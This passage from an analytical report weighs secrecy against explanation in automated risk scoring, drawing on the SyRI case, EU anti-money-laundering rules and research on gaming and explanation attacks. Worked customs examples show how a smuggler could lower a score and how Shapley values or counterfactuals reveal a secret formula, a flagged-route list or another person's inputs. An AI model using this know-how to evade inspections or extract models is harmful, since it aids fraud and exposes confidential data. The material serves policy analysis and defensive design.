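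The customs authority has the most influence before it signs the contract. It could require, as a condition of purchase, that the system show officers each input's points, and agree in return that officers may not copy or share them. After the purchase, it may have to pay for this change or do without it.

### How people game a rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model gaming as a game with two moves. A decision-maker publishes a rule f, which gives each case +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. A person whose real details are x can change them to y at a cost of c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises

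f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a rejected person changes their details only if the easiest successful change takes less than 2 units of effort. The decision-maker wants to judge people correctly on their original details, so it should account for these changes when choosing the rule.

Students from homes with many books tend to do better at school. If a school used the number of books to select applicants, parents could cheaply buy books that no one reads, and the number would soon stop predicting how well students do.

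In the customs example, suppose a smuggler has hidden goods in the shipment that scored 7, and an inspection would cost the smuggler €10,000. The benchmark value of the declared goods is €100,000 and the duty is 10 per cent. The smuggler needs a score below 6.

| Change | New score | Invented cost | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a value 19 per cent below the benchmark instead of 40 | 5.95 | €2,100 in extra duty | Yes |
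| Send the goods by an ordinary route | 5 | €4,000 in freight | Yes, if the smuggler knows which routes to avoid |
| Buy an established import firm | 4 | €30,000 | No |

An importer can easily change the value it declares but not its history, so telling importers that new firms get 3 points would do little harm. Telling them the threshold and the weight on declared value would let a smuggler work out exactly what to declare.

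The authority could change the rule instead of hiding it. If it recommended inspection at 5 points, a new importer on a flagged route would reach the threshold whatever value it declared. The smuggler would then have to change the route as well, which is difficult without the list of flagged routes. The authority could then publish the formula and keep only the list secret. However, officers would have to open more honest shipments, including those of new importers who use a flagged route and declare the full value.

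Hardt and colleagues developed an efficient method for finding such rules when the costs of changing details have a fairly simple structure. For arbitrary costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally hard. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of what it would cost spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

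Hardt and colleagues also warn that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from the outcomes. A smuggler who sends several cheap test shipments could learn much about the customs formula without seeing it. They accept, though, that secrecy may be necessary for accurate decisions in some cases.

### When secrecy hurts the decision-maker

Secrecy can make decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied a firm that uses a rule designed to withstand gaming but doesn't publish it. People guess the rule from the results of others they know and change their details to suit the guess. The "price of opacity" is

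error when people respond to their guess − error when they respond to the real rule

If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

Designers who expect people to game a rule set a higher threshold, assuming that qualified people will make the effort to meet it. When the rule is secret, some qualified people guess it wrong and fail. Even a small error in the guess can affect many people, because those who change their details tend to do just enough to pass the rule they guessed.

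Ghalme and colleagues simulated these responses with 20,222 records from Prosper, an American lending website. When applicants had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy raised the firm's error rate by about 9 percentage points. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results, far more than most people could gather. Roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under an open rule failed when they had seen very few results. Applicants with few connections on the site were particularly disadvantaged. One simulated applicant would have got the loan with their true details, but most of their contacts had been refused, so they misread the rule, changed those details and were refused too.

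The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy helps the firm. The result also assumes that the firm can't predict how people will guess, and that qualified people need to adjust their details. Loan applicants may well do so, for instance by using less of their credit. Honest importers rarely tailor a declaration to a risk score, so secrecy is less likely to backfire on a customs authority. Secrecy could still lead the authority to waste inspections on honest new importers who would have chosen another route if they had known theirs attracted attention.

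### Checking instead of hiding

A decision-maker can also make false details riskier to supply. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a person compares the honest way of qualifying with

cost of faking an input + chance of detection × loss if caught

In their example, earning a genuine credential costs 0.6, faking a statement of assets costs 0.2, and the loss if caught is 2. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, faking costs 0.3 on average (0.2 + 0.05 × 2), so the person fakes. With a 40 per cent chance, it costs 1.0 on average, so the person earns the credential. Whether people can profitably game an input therefore depends partly on how often someone checks it.

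Suppose the smuggler would lose €40,000 if customs found the declared value was false. Changing the declaration costs €2,100 and saves €10,000. If customs checked one declared value in five against the seller's records, the expected cost of the change would be 2,100 + 0.2 × 40,000 = €10,100, which is more than it saves. Customs could announce the rate of checks as long as it didn't reveal which declarations it would choose.

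Such checks take staff, and they sometimes lead to accusations against honest people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best amount of checking is the least that deters gaming. An authority that can't do even that much has a better case for secrecy than one that has never tried checking.

### How often gaming is a real danger

Legal scholars disagree about how much weight the risk of gaming deserves. *The algorithm game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes gaming and the responses to it in areas such as credit scoring, hiring and criminal investigation. Algorithms use stand-ins to estimate qualities that are hard to measure, people change the stand-ins, and designers then correct the algorithm. Bambauer and Zarsky find that laws which encourage or discourage these moves have mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy. A general rule for or against disclosure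 would therefore have drawbacks.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think that governments and companies exaggerate the danger. They argue that people can game an algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure, and that the risk depends on three things:

- how closely the input is tied to what the decision-maker really wants to know
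- how easily people can alter the input
- whether altering it leads to a wrong decision.

Revealing that the customs system looks at prices can improve one person's behaviour and help another avoid detection. If an importer who has been understating prices starts to declare the full value, the score falls, but so does the fraud, and the authority has lost nothing by the disclosure. But if a smuggler declares the full value to hide other goods, the lower score leads to a wrong decision.

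Cofone and Strandburg's test seems more useful than a general claim about gaming because it requires an agency to give reasons for each item. The agency still needs evidence for those reasons, and there is little field evidence. Ghalme and colleagues mention volunteers in Germany who collected people's credit scores to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. This shows that people try to learn secret rules, but not that they then game them. The lending and spam experiments used real records but simulated the responses, so an agency can't use them to estimate how many people would change their behaviour if it published a rule.

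### Protecting investigations

Some rules are secret because disclosure would help people avoid detection or warn them that they are under suspicion. Rules for choosing which tax returns to audit are a common example of the first reason. Under section 6103 of the US tax code, no law can compel the tax authority to disclose these standards, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax assessment, collection or enforcement.

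The provision covers much more than a threshold, including the data used to set the standards. An obvious objection is that the Treasury Secretary, who is responsible for the tax authority, also decides whether the harm from disclosure is serious enough. NYU Law's *Inner Workings* lists tax auditing among the uses for which governments and companies often say they need secrecy to prevent gaming. By Cofone and Strandburg's test, the case for secrecy is strong for income that only the taxpayer reports, and weaker for wages that an employer also reports. The provision limits what outsiders can demand, but it doesn't require the tax authority to hide its reasons from the auditor who examines a return.

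The European Union's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation will apply to banks and most other covered businesses from 10 July 2027. A bank that suspects a transaction involves criminal money must report it to the national financial intelligence unit. To keep suspects from being warned, Article 73 forbids the bank and its employees from telling the customer about the report, or that the bank is assessing or has assessed the transaction for suspicion. Lawyers call such a disclosure "tipping off".

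Article 76 allows banks to use AI in decisions about customers, but a person must have a meaningful role in certain decisions, such as refusing or ending a business relationship. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion. This exception does not cover all work on financial crime. A bank that turns down a new customer because a document has expired, for example, still has to explain why.

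The exception can be hard to use without revealing that a report exists. If a bank explained every account closure except those linked to a report, customers would soon work out that no explanation meant a report. A bank could give everyone a vague explanation, but innocent customers would then get less information than the law is meant to give them. A true but partial reason, such as incomplete paperwork, may be the safest answer when one exists.

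This secrecy does not apply to the analyst who handles the alert. Banks must assess a transaction against every relevant fact they know, and Article 77 requires them to keep an unredacted record of the information they considered, whether or not they file a report. An analyst could hardly write that record from a risk score alone. The regulation therefore gives the bank a reason to tell its analyst more than it tells its customer.

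### The Dutch SyRI case

The Dutch government also argued that disclosure would help wrongdoers when it defended SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) in court. SyRI linked records from several public bodies to find people and companies that might be committing benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) reports that the government introduced SyRI despite major objections from the data-protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation.

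According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax administration and other bodies formed an alliance and asked the social affairs minister to run SyRI. The ministry could combine data on work, tax, property, housing, fines and exclusion from benefits, among other things. If the analysis indicated an increased risk, the minister sent the alliance a "risk report" naming a person or company as worth investigating.

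The method grew out of earlier projects, including one that used water consumption to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Between 2008 and 2014, government teams carried out 160 joint anti-fraud projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its forerunners. They completed 21 of these, and 19 of the completed projects focused on particular neighbourhoods. SyRI got its own legal basis in 2014, and five more projects followed from 2015 onward.

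Investigators learned more than the people they investigated. By law, a risk report had to include the finding of increased risk, the analysis and the relevant data, and everyone with access to that data had to keep it confidential. The people named in the reports could ask whether they were in the register, but the government did not notify them.

A coalition of civil-society groups and two private individuals sued the state over SyRI, and a federation of trade unions joined them. According to The Next Web's *Court orders moratorium on black box AI that detects welfare fraud* (2020), the government refused to tell the court how SyRI worked, where its data came from or how it determined risk, because criminals might learn from the information. The government also stressed that people, not software, made the decisions.

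The court ruled against the state on 5 February 2020. It found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In particular, it found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court therefore declared that the legislation had no binding effect. Human Rights Watch (2020) adds that the court was not persuaded that the authorities had to hide how the risk model worked, and that the secrecy made it nearly impossible for people under suspicion to challenge an investigation.

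The state's argument was plausible for some details. Someone committing housing fraud might adjust their water use at a false address if they knew what level attracted attention. But the state withheld both the details and the general method from the judges and the public, so nobody outside could check whether the model worked or treated poor neighbourhoods unfairly. The court condemned the legislation "in its current form", so the judgment doesn't rule out every secret threshold. A government would probably have a better chance of keeping thresholds secret if it published the kinds of data it used and the general method, and let a court see the rest.

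### Other people's personal data

An explanation may also include information about people other than the affected person. Under the GDPR, a person's access to their own data should not adversely affect the rights of others, but this cannot justify refusing all information. The CJEU says that, where possible, organisations should provide the data in a way that doesn't infringe other people's rights. A law that restricts access to protect others must be necessary and proportionate.

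In the Austrian case, a mobile-phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. A court-appointed expert thought she needed other people's scores from the six months before and after her own to check whether the credit company had described its method accurately. Those scores would have been good evidence, but they were also those people's personal data.

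Most explanations don't need such data. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman how far a change in her own data would have changed the result. This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, need not mention anyone else. A deployer that refuses to give any reasons because of other people's privacy should therefore have to explain why a counterfactual won't work. However, a counterfactual would not let the woman verify that the company was telling the truth, which was the expert's concern.

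Operators often have a legitimate need for third-party data. A social worker can't assess a child's safety without knowing about the adults in the home, even if the mother isn't allowed to see her partner's record. The customs officer needs less, and can learn that 6 of 20 similar shipments broke a rule without seeing the names of the 20 importers. If there is only one similar shipment, though, even a count might identify the firm to an officer who knows the port.

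### What to withhold from operators

Gauci criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish public disclosure from confidential disclosure to a regulator. Disclosure to operators falls between the two. Operators have duties of confidentiality, but they far outnumber regulators, which makes a secret shared with them less safe. They also deal with the people who would most like to know the rules. A customs officer, for example, might take a bribe or leave to advise importers.

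That risk justifies limiting what each officer can see, but not hiding the reasons for the case in front of them. The officer can learn that this route is on the list without being able to download the list. The authority can also record who looks up which cases, which may help it trace a leak.

Operators who enter the data themselves could use knowledge of the model to manipulate its output. Unlike a customs officer, who doesn't set the declared value, an Allegheny call screener chooses the type of allegation and might choose a milder one to keep the score down. The county could address this more directly by comparing a sample of entries with the original calls than by hiding the model from everyone.

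Some officials should see less for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. The Allegheny investigators, for example, don't see the score. Keeping judgments independent is a good reason to hide a recommendation from someone who is supposed to reach their own view, but not from the person whose job is to accept or reject it.

For the customs system, these arguments lead to different answers for the importer and the officer.

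| Item | Withhold from the importer? | Withhold from the officer? |
|---|---|---|
| Points for each input in this case | In part, since they reveal the weights | No |
| Threshold | Yes, while the declared value is cheap to change and seldom checked | No, because a score of 7 means little without it |
| Source code | Yes, if it is a trade secret | Yes, because the officer has no use for it |
| Full list of flagged routes | Yes | Yes, but show whether this route is on it |
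| Other firms' records | Yes, unless the authority can make them anonymous | Names yes, totals usually no |
| The recommendation to inspect | Until the inspection | No |

The route is the hardest item. An officer who sees only that a route is listed can't tell whether the reason for listing it still holds, but that reason may come from an informant whom the authority has to protect even from its own staff. The authority could still show when analysts last reviewed the listing and give officers a way to query it.

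## How explanations reveal the model and the data

The customs officer needs to see the points for each input and whether the route is on the flagged list. Both reveal information that the authority and the software company want to keep confidential. Someone who collects enough explanations can sometimes work out the formula behind them, or another person's data. Two explanations are enough to work out the customs system's formula, whereas researchers have needed millions of queries to copy some image models.

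### Three kinds of leak

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations and sorted the attacks into three kinds. In model extraction, the attacker builds a copy of a secret model from its answers and explanations. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a given record was in the training data. In reconstruction, the attacker works out the private inputs of a case from its explanation.

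Extraction mainly harms the provider, and membership inference harms people whose records trained the model. Reconstruction can harm anyone the system scores. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Dara and colleagues, 2025) points out that those at risk include the system's current users, who may never have been in the training data.

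Attackers can often learn something from the recommendations alone, so the leak due to the explanation is a difference:

leak = attack success with the explanation − attack success without it

Measuring how much explanations help an attacker requires keeping everything else the same, including what the attacker already knows and the number of queries (cases the attacker submits to the system). Many published results don't isolate this effect because the researchers also improved other parts of the attack.

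In a comparison that Oksuz and colleagues consider relatively clean, Yan and others trained copies of image classifiers on predictions alone and then on predictions plus explanations. The explanations raised the copies' accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on two sets of simple images and by up to 9 points on photographs.

### Recovering the customs formula

Suppose an attacker has the Shapley values for two customs shipments. One is the shipment that scored 7. The other has a known importer, an ordinary route and a declared value 10 per cent below the benchmark.

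| Input | First shipment: input, attribution | Second shipment: input, attribution | Difference in attribution | Difference in input | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New importer | 1, 2.4 | 0, −0.6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged route | 1, 1.8 | 0, −0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Value shortfall | 4, 1.5 | 1, 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |

Each Shapley value is the input's weight × (value − average). Subtracting one shipment's Shapley value from another's for the same input cancels the average, and dividing the result by the difference in the input gives the weight. The attacker can then calculate the average as value − Shapley value/weight, which for new importers is 1 − 2.4/3 = 0.2. If the screen shows plain points instead of Shapley values, a single shipment reveals all three weights, since each is the points divided by the input value (3/1, 2/1 and 2/4).

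The first shipment's counterfactual reveals the threshold, which the attributions don't contain. The counterfactual's limit was a declared value 20 per cent below the benchmark, where the formula gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A smuggler with a new firm and a flagged route doesn't need the formula, because the counterfactual gives the value to declare.

Hiding the attributions would not protect the formula if the system still answered counterfactual questions. An attacker could ask, for each combination of importer and route, how far below the benchmark the value can fall before the system recommends inspection. The answers would be 20 per cent for a new importer on a flagged route, 60 for a new importer alone and 80 for a flagged route alone. These match the system's rule list and are enough to predict every recommendation. If the attacker also guesses that the system adds up points, the three limits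 fix the weights relative to the threshold: for a threshold of 6, a new importer adds 3 points, a flagged route adds 2 and each 10 per cent below the benchmark adds 0.5.

The subtraction recovers the exact weights because the formula is linear, the attributions are exact and the attacker knows the inputs. If the software estimates the attributions by sampling, the recovered weights will be approximate. If one input changes the effect of another, the model has no fixed weights to recover.

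The explanation also reveals whether a route is on the flagged list, which an importer might not know. The route's attribution is 1.8 if it is on the list and −0.2 if it isn't. Importers could compare explanations to rebuild the list one route at a time, which would probably worry the authority more than disclosing the weights.

### Copying larger models

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies explanations based on gradients. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes with each input, and some image tools display it as a heatmap. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one query reveals them all.

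Milli and colleagues extended this to small neural networks with one hidden layer. Such a network behaves like a linear formula within each region of inputs, and crossing into the next region switches one hidden unit on or off. An attacker searches for two nearby points with different gradients. The difference between the gradients gives the weights of the unit that switched, except for their sign, and a further step recovers the signs. For h hidden units, the method needs roughly h log h queries, however many inputs there are. Without gradients, the number of queries also grows with the number of inputs.

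For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the original's outputs and gradients. A copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. For a similar network trained on photographs, the figures were 100 with gradients and 10,000 without. For two bigger photograph models, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

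The attackers in these tests had 10,000 images of the right kind to use as queries. When they had to use random noise instead, gradients still helped with the digits, but the copies of the photograph models were poor with or without gradients. Gradients helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 network to copy VGG11. Smoothing the gradients, as some tools do to make clearer heatmaps, made practically no difference to the attack. But the attackers received exact numbers, and an analyst looking at a coloured overlay on an X-ray image presumably gets much less information.

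Counterfactuals help attackers by giving them examples from both sides of the model's decision boundary, because each query returns the model's decision and a similar case with a different decision. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) used such pairs to train copies of a neural network that predicts whether an American adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The table shows how often the copies agreed with the original.

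| What the attacker knows about the population | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has similar real records | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how common each value is, such as each age or job | 86% | 93–94% |
| Nothing | 82% | 84–86% |

For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on about 8,000 predictions without counterfactuals, and it agreed with the original 81 per cent of the time. This comparison may make the attack look more effective than it was. The copy got 76 per cent of incomes right, which is about the share of people in the data who earn $50,000 or less, so it may have learned little more than to predict that everyone falls in that group. If so, an attacker could reach 81 per cent agreement with almost no effort, and the attacker with no background knowledge gained little from the counterfactuals. The other two rows still show a substantial leak.

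Attackers can sometimes recover a model exactly. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, did this for decision trees and for random forests, which combine many trees. Their method has four steps:

1. Take the whole range of possible inputs and submit the case at its centre.
2. Ask for the closest case within that range that would get a different decision.
3. Note which inputs changed and to what values. Each marks a place where the tree splits, so divide the range there.
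4. Repeat for each part until no part contains a case with a different decision.

In one example, a decision tree has two inputs that run from 0 to 1, and the attacker starts at (0.5, 0.5). The system returns (0.5, 0.4), which reveals a split at 0.4 on the second input. The attacker's finished copy of the tree gives the same answer as the original for every input. The attack usually took far fewer queries than an earlier exact attack, although the worst-case number rises steeply with the number of inputs the tree uses.

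The method requires a service that always returns the closest counterfactual and lets the attacker confine the search to a chosen range. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *CUTPURSE* that real services rarely meet this condition. Returning approximate counterfactuals would stop the exact attack but not necessarily others. Khouna and colleagues tested attacks that train a copy of the model, as Aïvodji's does. The copies were better with approximate counterfactuals than with the closest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

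### How much attributions add on tabular data

Most decision-support systems for customs, credit or child protection use tabular data rather than images. Magara and colleagues tested whether attributions help attackers copy models that use this kind of data. They started from AUTOLYCUS, an earlier attack by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday. It uses LIME or SHAP to find the most important inputs in a case, then changes those inputs to create the next queries.

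Magara and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice of inputs and kept the rest of the attack the same. Across six data sets and five types of model, the SHAP ranking lowered the copies' agreement with the original by an average of 0.16 percentage points compared with the random choice, and the LIME ranking lowered it by 0.64. Neither average was distinguishable from zero, but individual results varied widely. On mushroom data, the SHAP ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 for a logistic regression, a simple weighted model.

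The ranges in the LIME output did help the attack. LIME sorts numerical inputs into ranges, such as 10 to 30 per cent below the benchmark, and the attack used the ends of each range to choose new values to try. This added 6.7 points on average and as much as 41 points in one case. But LIME's default ranges come from the quartiles of its background data and don't depend on the model. Attackers who calculated quartiles from their own data did just as well, sometimes with only one example of each class. The service's ranges were consistently better, by about 5 points, only when the attackers had no examples of most of the classes.

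Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses no explanations. On data with numerical inputs, its copies of the model agreed with the original 7 percentage points more often than the copies AUTOLYCUS made using full LIME explanations. According to the leakage formula, the explanations added little that a capable attacker could not get elsewhere. However, the attackers had some realistic data and knew the type of model and the probability behind each answer.

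AUTOLYCUS uses only the order of the attributions, so these results don't contradict the customs calculation. An attacker learns little from knowing that the importer matters more than the route, but can set up equations from exact attributions such as 2.4 and 1.8. The study therefore isn't evidence that exact attributions are safe to release, especially for a simple points system.

### Finding out who was in the training data

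Membership inference would matter more for a child-protection tool than for customs. Learning that a family is in the Colorado tool's training data would reveal that someone had reported them, whereas learning that an importer is in the customs data reveals little, because every importer files declarations.

Explanations can reveal whether a case was in the training data, because models often behave slightly differently on cases they trained on than on new ones. Training tends to move the decision boundary away from the training cases. An explanation can show how far a case is from the boundary, and a counterfactual shows this directly.

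The attack's results vary greatly. Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and others tested it on counterfactuals meant to help people obtain a better decision. Its strongest result was on home-loan data, where it scored 0.679 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In several tests on income and diabetes data, it did little better than guessing.

Averages can hide a few confident identifications, so researchers also measure the share of training-data members an attack finds while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of non-members. On the home-loan data, the attack found 5.13 per cent of members. If an attack with the same rates tested 1,000 families, 100 of whom were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 5 and wrongly flag about 9, so most of the families it flagged would not have been in the data.

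Other attacks have worked better. When Ezzeddine and others added counterfactuals to an attack on a model trained on brain recordings, the attack's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent. Liu and others attacked image models with seven explanation methods and scored between 0.915 and 0.931 on the scale Pawelczyk used. But their attack also altered images in a new way, and a version without explanations was still much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the result.

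### Reconstructing private inputs

Once an attacker knows the customs weights and averages, another importer's attributions reveal that importer's inputs. Suppose the attacker finds a page with the attributions 2.4, −0.2 and 2.5 and nothing else. Each input is the average plus the attribution divided by the weight:

- new importer: 0.2 + 2.4/3 = 1
- flagged route: 0.1 − 0.2/2 = 0
- value shortfall: 1 + 2.5/0.5 = 6.

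The shipment must therefore have had a new importer, an ordinary route and a declared value 60 per cent below the benchmark. Even if an authority had removed these inputs before sharing the page, a reader could still have worked them out.

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, used explanation tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM to show that similar attacks work approximately on more complex models. The attacker submits their own cases, trains a small network to turn attributions back into inputs, and applies it to someone else's explanation. After 100 queries, the reconstructed inputs were off by an average of about 10 per cent of their range. An attacker with no realistic data could submit random cases instead and still recover at least 30 per cent of the inputs, with an average error of 14 per cent.

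The error depended heavily on the type of explanation. For a neural network trained on the income data, Luo and colleagues measured these average errors, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| What the attacker had | Average error |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.077 |
| LIME weights | 0.188 |
| A random draw from realistic values | 0.193 |

The attack recovered almost nothing from LIME, but Luo and colleagues designed it for Shapley values, and a different attack might do better. The random draw is a weak baseline, because always guessing a middle value for each input would give a smaller error, but the Shapley result is still far better than guessing. Reconstruction worked less well on models made of many decision trees and best on the inputs that most affected the output.

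Removing a sensitive attribute from a model's inputs doesn't always keep it confidential. Oksuz and colleagues describe experiments in which Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race or sex from explanations, even when the model had never used those attributes. This was possible because other inputs were correlated with the missing attribute, and the explanations showed how those inputs had affected the result. Zhao and others used heatmaps to help reconstruct the images that a model had analysed.

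These attacks matter only if the attacker doesn't already have the inputs. The customs officer normally sees the declaration beside its explanation, so there is nothing to reconstruct. The attacks become a danger when someone treats the attributions as anonymous and stores or shares them less carefully than the declaration.

### Five ways to obtain explanations

Most of these experiments assume that attackers can submit cases and receive explanations at will. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five ways of getting explanations and argue that the risk depends as much on how an attacker gets them as on the explanation method. The table applies these five ways to customs.

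| How the attacker gets explanations | In the customs system | If only vetted officers see explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The system explains cases that the attacker submits | An importer receives reasons for each inspection | Possible for a dishonest officer, or if officers pass reasons on |
| The attacker works them out from the recommendations | An importer notes which shipments customs opens | Possible but slow |
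| Someone else's explanation leaks or is shared | A thief copies stored explanations | Realistic |
| The attacker has inside access to the model or its training | A developer at the software company | Realistic, but restricting officers doesn't affect it |
| The provider releases a simplified version of the whole model | The authority publishes a summary of its rules | Only if the authority publishes one |

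Restricting explanations to vetted officers removes the easiest attack, in which an outsider sends thousands of cheap queries to an online service. Working out the rules from inspections alone is expensive in customs because every test requires a real shipment, and most smugglers could not send a thousand. Explanations are therefore especially valuable to an attacker, since they can reduce the number of shipments needed from hundreds to a handful.

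A dishonest officer is a realistic threat. The officer could recover the customs weights from two ordinary cases without leaving anything unusual in the system's logs. Copying a complex model would take longer but might not require unusual behaviour either. Aïvodji and colleagues' best-informed attacker used ordinary records and didn't need to adapt later queries to earlier answers, so a normal caseload with counterfactuals might be enough to copy a model. An operator who can change the inputs and rerun a case, as some Allegheny staff did to understand their tool, can probe the model even more freely. But an officer who wants to help a smuggler hardly needs to attack the model, because a single remark about the threshold would be enough.

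A single leaked explanation that contains only Shapley values reveals little about the customs formula, because it gives the attacker three numbers, and the attacker needs three weights and three averages. A stolen archive of explanations would be much worse, because it could contain enough cases to recover the formula and the inputs of every importer in it. Luo and colleagues note that companies may send explanations to outside firms for analysis and that customers may post theirs on social media.

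Passing reasons on to affected people is the hardest leak to control, because the law may require it. One importer may not learn much about a complex model from a few explanations, but people can pool what they receive, as volunteers in Germany did with their credit scores. An agent who files declarations for many importers could pool their explanations without organising anyone. In the customs system, three importers with different combinations of importer and route could compare their counterfactuals and learn all three limits.

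The risk of leaks from reasons written in prose is harder to assess. Oksuz and colleagues found little mature research on attacks that use text explanations. A sentence such as "the declared value is unusually low" gives an attacker no numbers to subtract. However, a language model given the informant's report might repeat part of it, revealing the secret without an attack.

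## Technical ways to give reasons and protect the secret

The simplest protection is to keep confidential material away from the software that writes the reasons. A language model can't repeat an informant's report that it never received, but the officer may then have nothing to check. Other measures make the reasons less detailed, restrict who sees them or add random errors. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs protect the model while software computes or checks an explanation, but the finished explanation can still reveal confidential information.

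### Reason codes, rankings and rounding

A reason code is a standard phrase that the deployer writes in advance. American lenders often use phrases such as "length of employment" to tell people why they were refused credit. For the example shipment, the customs software would pick "new importer", "flagged route" and "low value". The software can only choose phrases from the deployer's list, so it can't add a confidential detail of its own.

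Codes hide the weights and the threshold, but the officer can no longer redo the sum. If the officer finds that the importer is an old firm, the example shipment no longer needs inspection, but a similar one that scores 9 because its value is 80 per cent below the benchmark still does. Both shipments have the same three codes, so the officer can't tell whether the finding cancels the inspection.

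The software could solve this problem by letting the officer correct a fact and see the new recommendation without any numbers. Each correction would reveal a little about the formula, so the authority should ask for evidence to support it and keep a record of it.

Rankings and rounded numbers give the officer more than codes do, and they also leak more.

| Form | What the officer sees | What someone could still work out |
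|---|---|---|
| Codes | New importer, flagged route, low value | Which inputs count, and that this route is on the list |
| Ranking by points | New importer first; route and value tied | The ratio of the weights, from cases where the order changes |
| Rounded points | 3, 2, 2 | Two weights exactly and the third roughly |
| Rounded Shapley values | 2, 2, 2 | Little from one case, more from many |

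The declared value ranks above the route when it is more than 40 per cent below the benchmark, and above the importer when it is more than 60 per cent below. An officer who noticed both changes would know that the weights are in the ratio 6 to 4 to 1, the same as 3, 2 and 0.5. Finding the ratio this way takes many more cases than subtracting exact attributions. For more complex models, Magara and colleagues found that the order of the attributions hardly helped attackers.

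Rounding to whole points doesn't protect the weights 3 and 2, because they are already whole numbers, and it only partly hides the third weight. A value 40 per cent below the benchmark shows as 2 points, so the third weight is between 0.375 and 0.625. A value 80 per cent below shows as 4 points, which narrows the range to 0.44 to 0.56. Rounding the Shapley values protects more, but the officer can no longer see that the new importer mattered most.

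### Different views for different roles

Role-based views show each person only the details their job requires. They can hide any secret, such as the full list of flagged routes, from users who don't need it.

Hiding one score on a screen may not keep it secret. Suppose the officer sees a total of 7, with 3 points for the importer, 2 for the value and "restricted" for the route. The officer can subtract to find that the route scored 2. If the restricted line appears only when the route is on the list, it also reveals that the route is listed. The authority would have to hide the total or a second score, and show the restricted line in every case.

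Stored explanations need the same restrictions, since they can reveal other importers' inputs. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encryption, time limits on storage, access only for those who need it, and a record of who opened what. They classify access control as a proposal because the studies they reviewed did not test it against attacks. Access control can't stop an authorised person from passing on what they have read, or two people who are shown different information from comparing it.

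### Query limits and logs

Limiting the number of explanations makes a complex model slower to copy, but it does little to protect the customs formula, which someone can work out from two ordinary cases. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts.

Logs are more useful against attacks that need invented cases. For instance, the method that recovers decision trees repeatedly queries the exact middle of a range, and few real shipments would fit that pattern. But a strict limit also prevents honest exploration, such as the reruns from which some Allegheny screeners learned how their tool behaved. A deployer could allow such exploration on practice cases, although the answers would still reveal something about the model.

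### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects individual records by adding calibrated noise. Let x and y be two sets of data that differ by one record, and let M be a random procedure that produces an output, such as an explanation. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and more noise.

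The definition also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of outputs that would make an attacker conclude "this family was in the training data". Ignoring delta, the attacker is at most e^ε times as likely to conclude this when the family was in the data as when it was not. The table applies this limit to an attack that flags 1 per cent of families who were not in the data.

| Epsilon | e^ε | Most members the attack could find |
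|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Over 99.9% |

An epsilon of 1 would have ruled out the home-loan attack that found 5.13 per cent of members. An epsilon of 8 gives almost no guarantee against such an attack, although real attacks may achieve far less than it allows.

Suppose the officer's screen shows how many similar shipments broke a rule, and the true count is 6. Adding or removing one shipment changes this count by at most 1, so the software can add noise with an average size of 1/ε. With an ε of 1, the screen might show 5 or 7, which is still useful. With an ε of 0.1, the average error is 10, which makes the figure useless.

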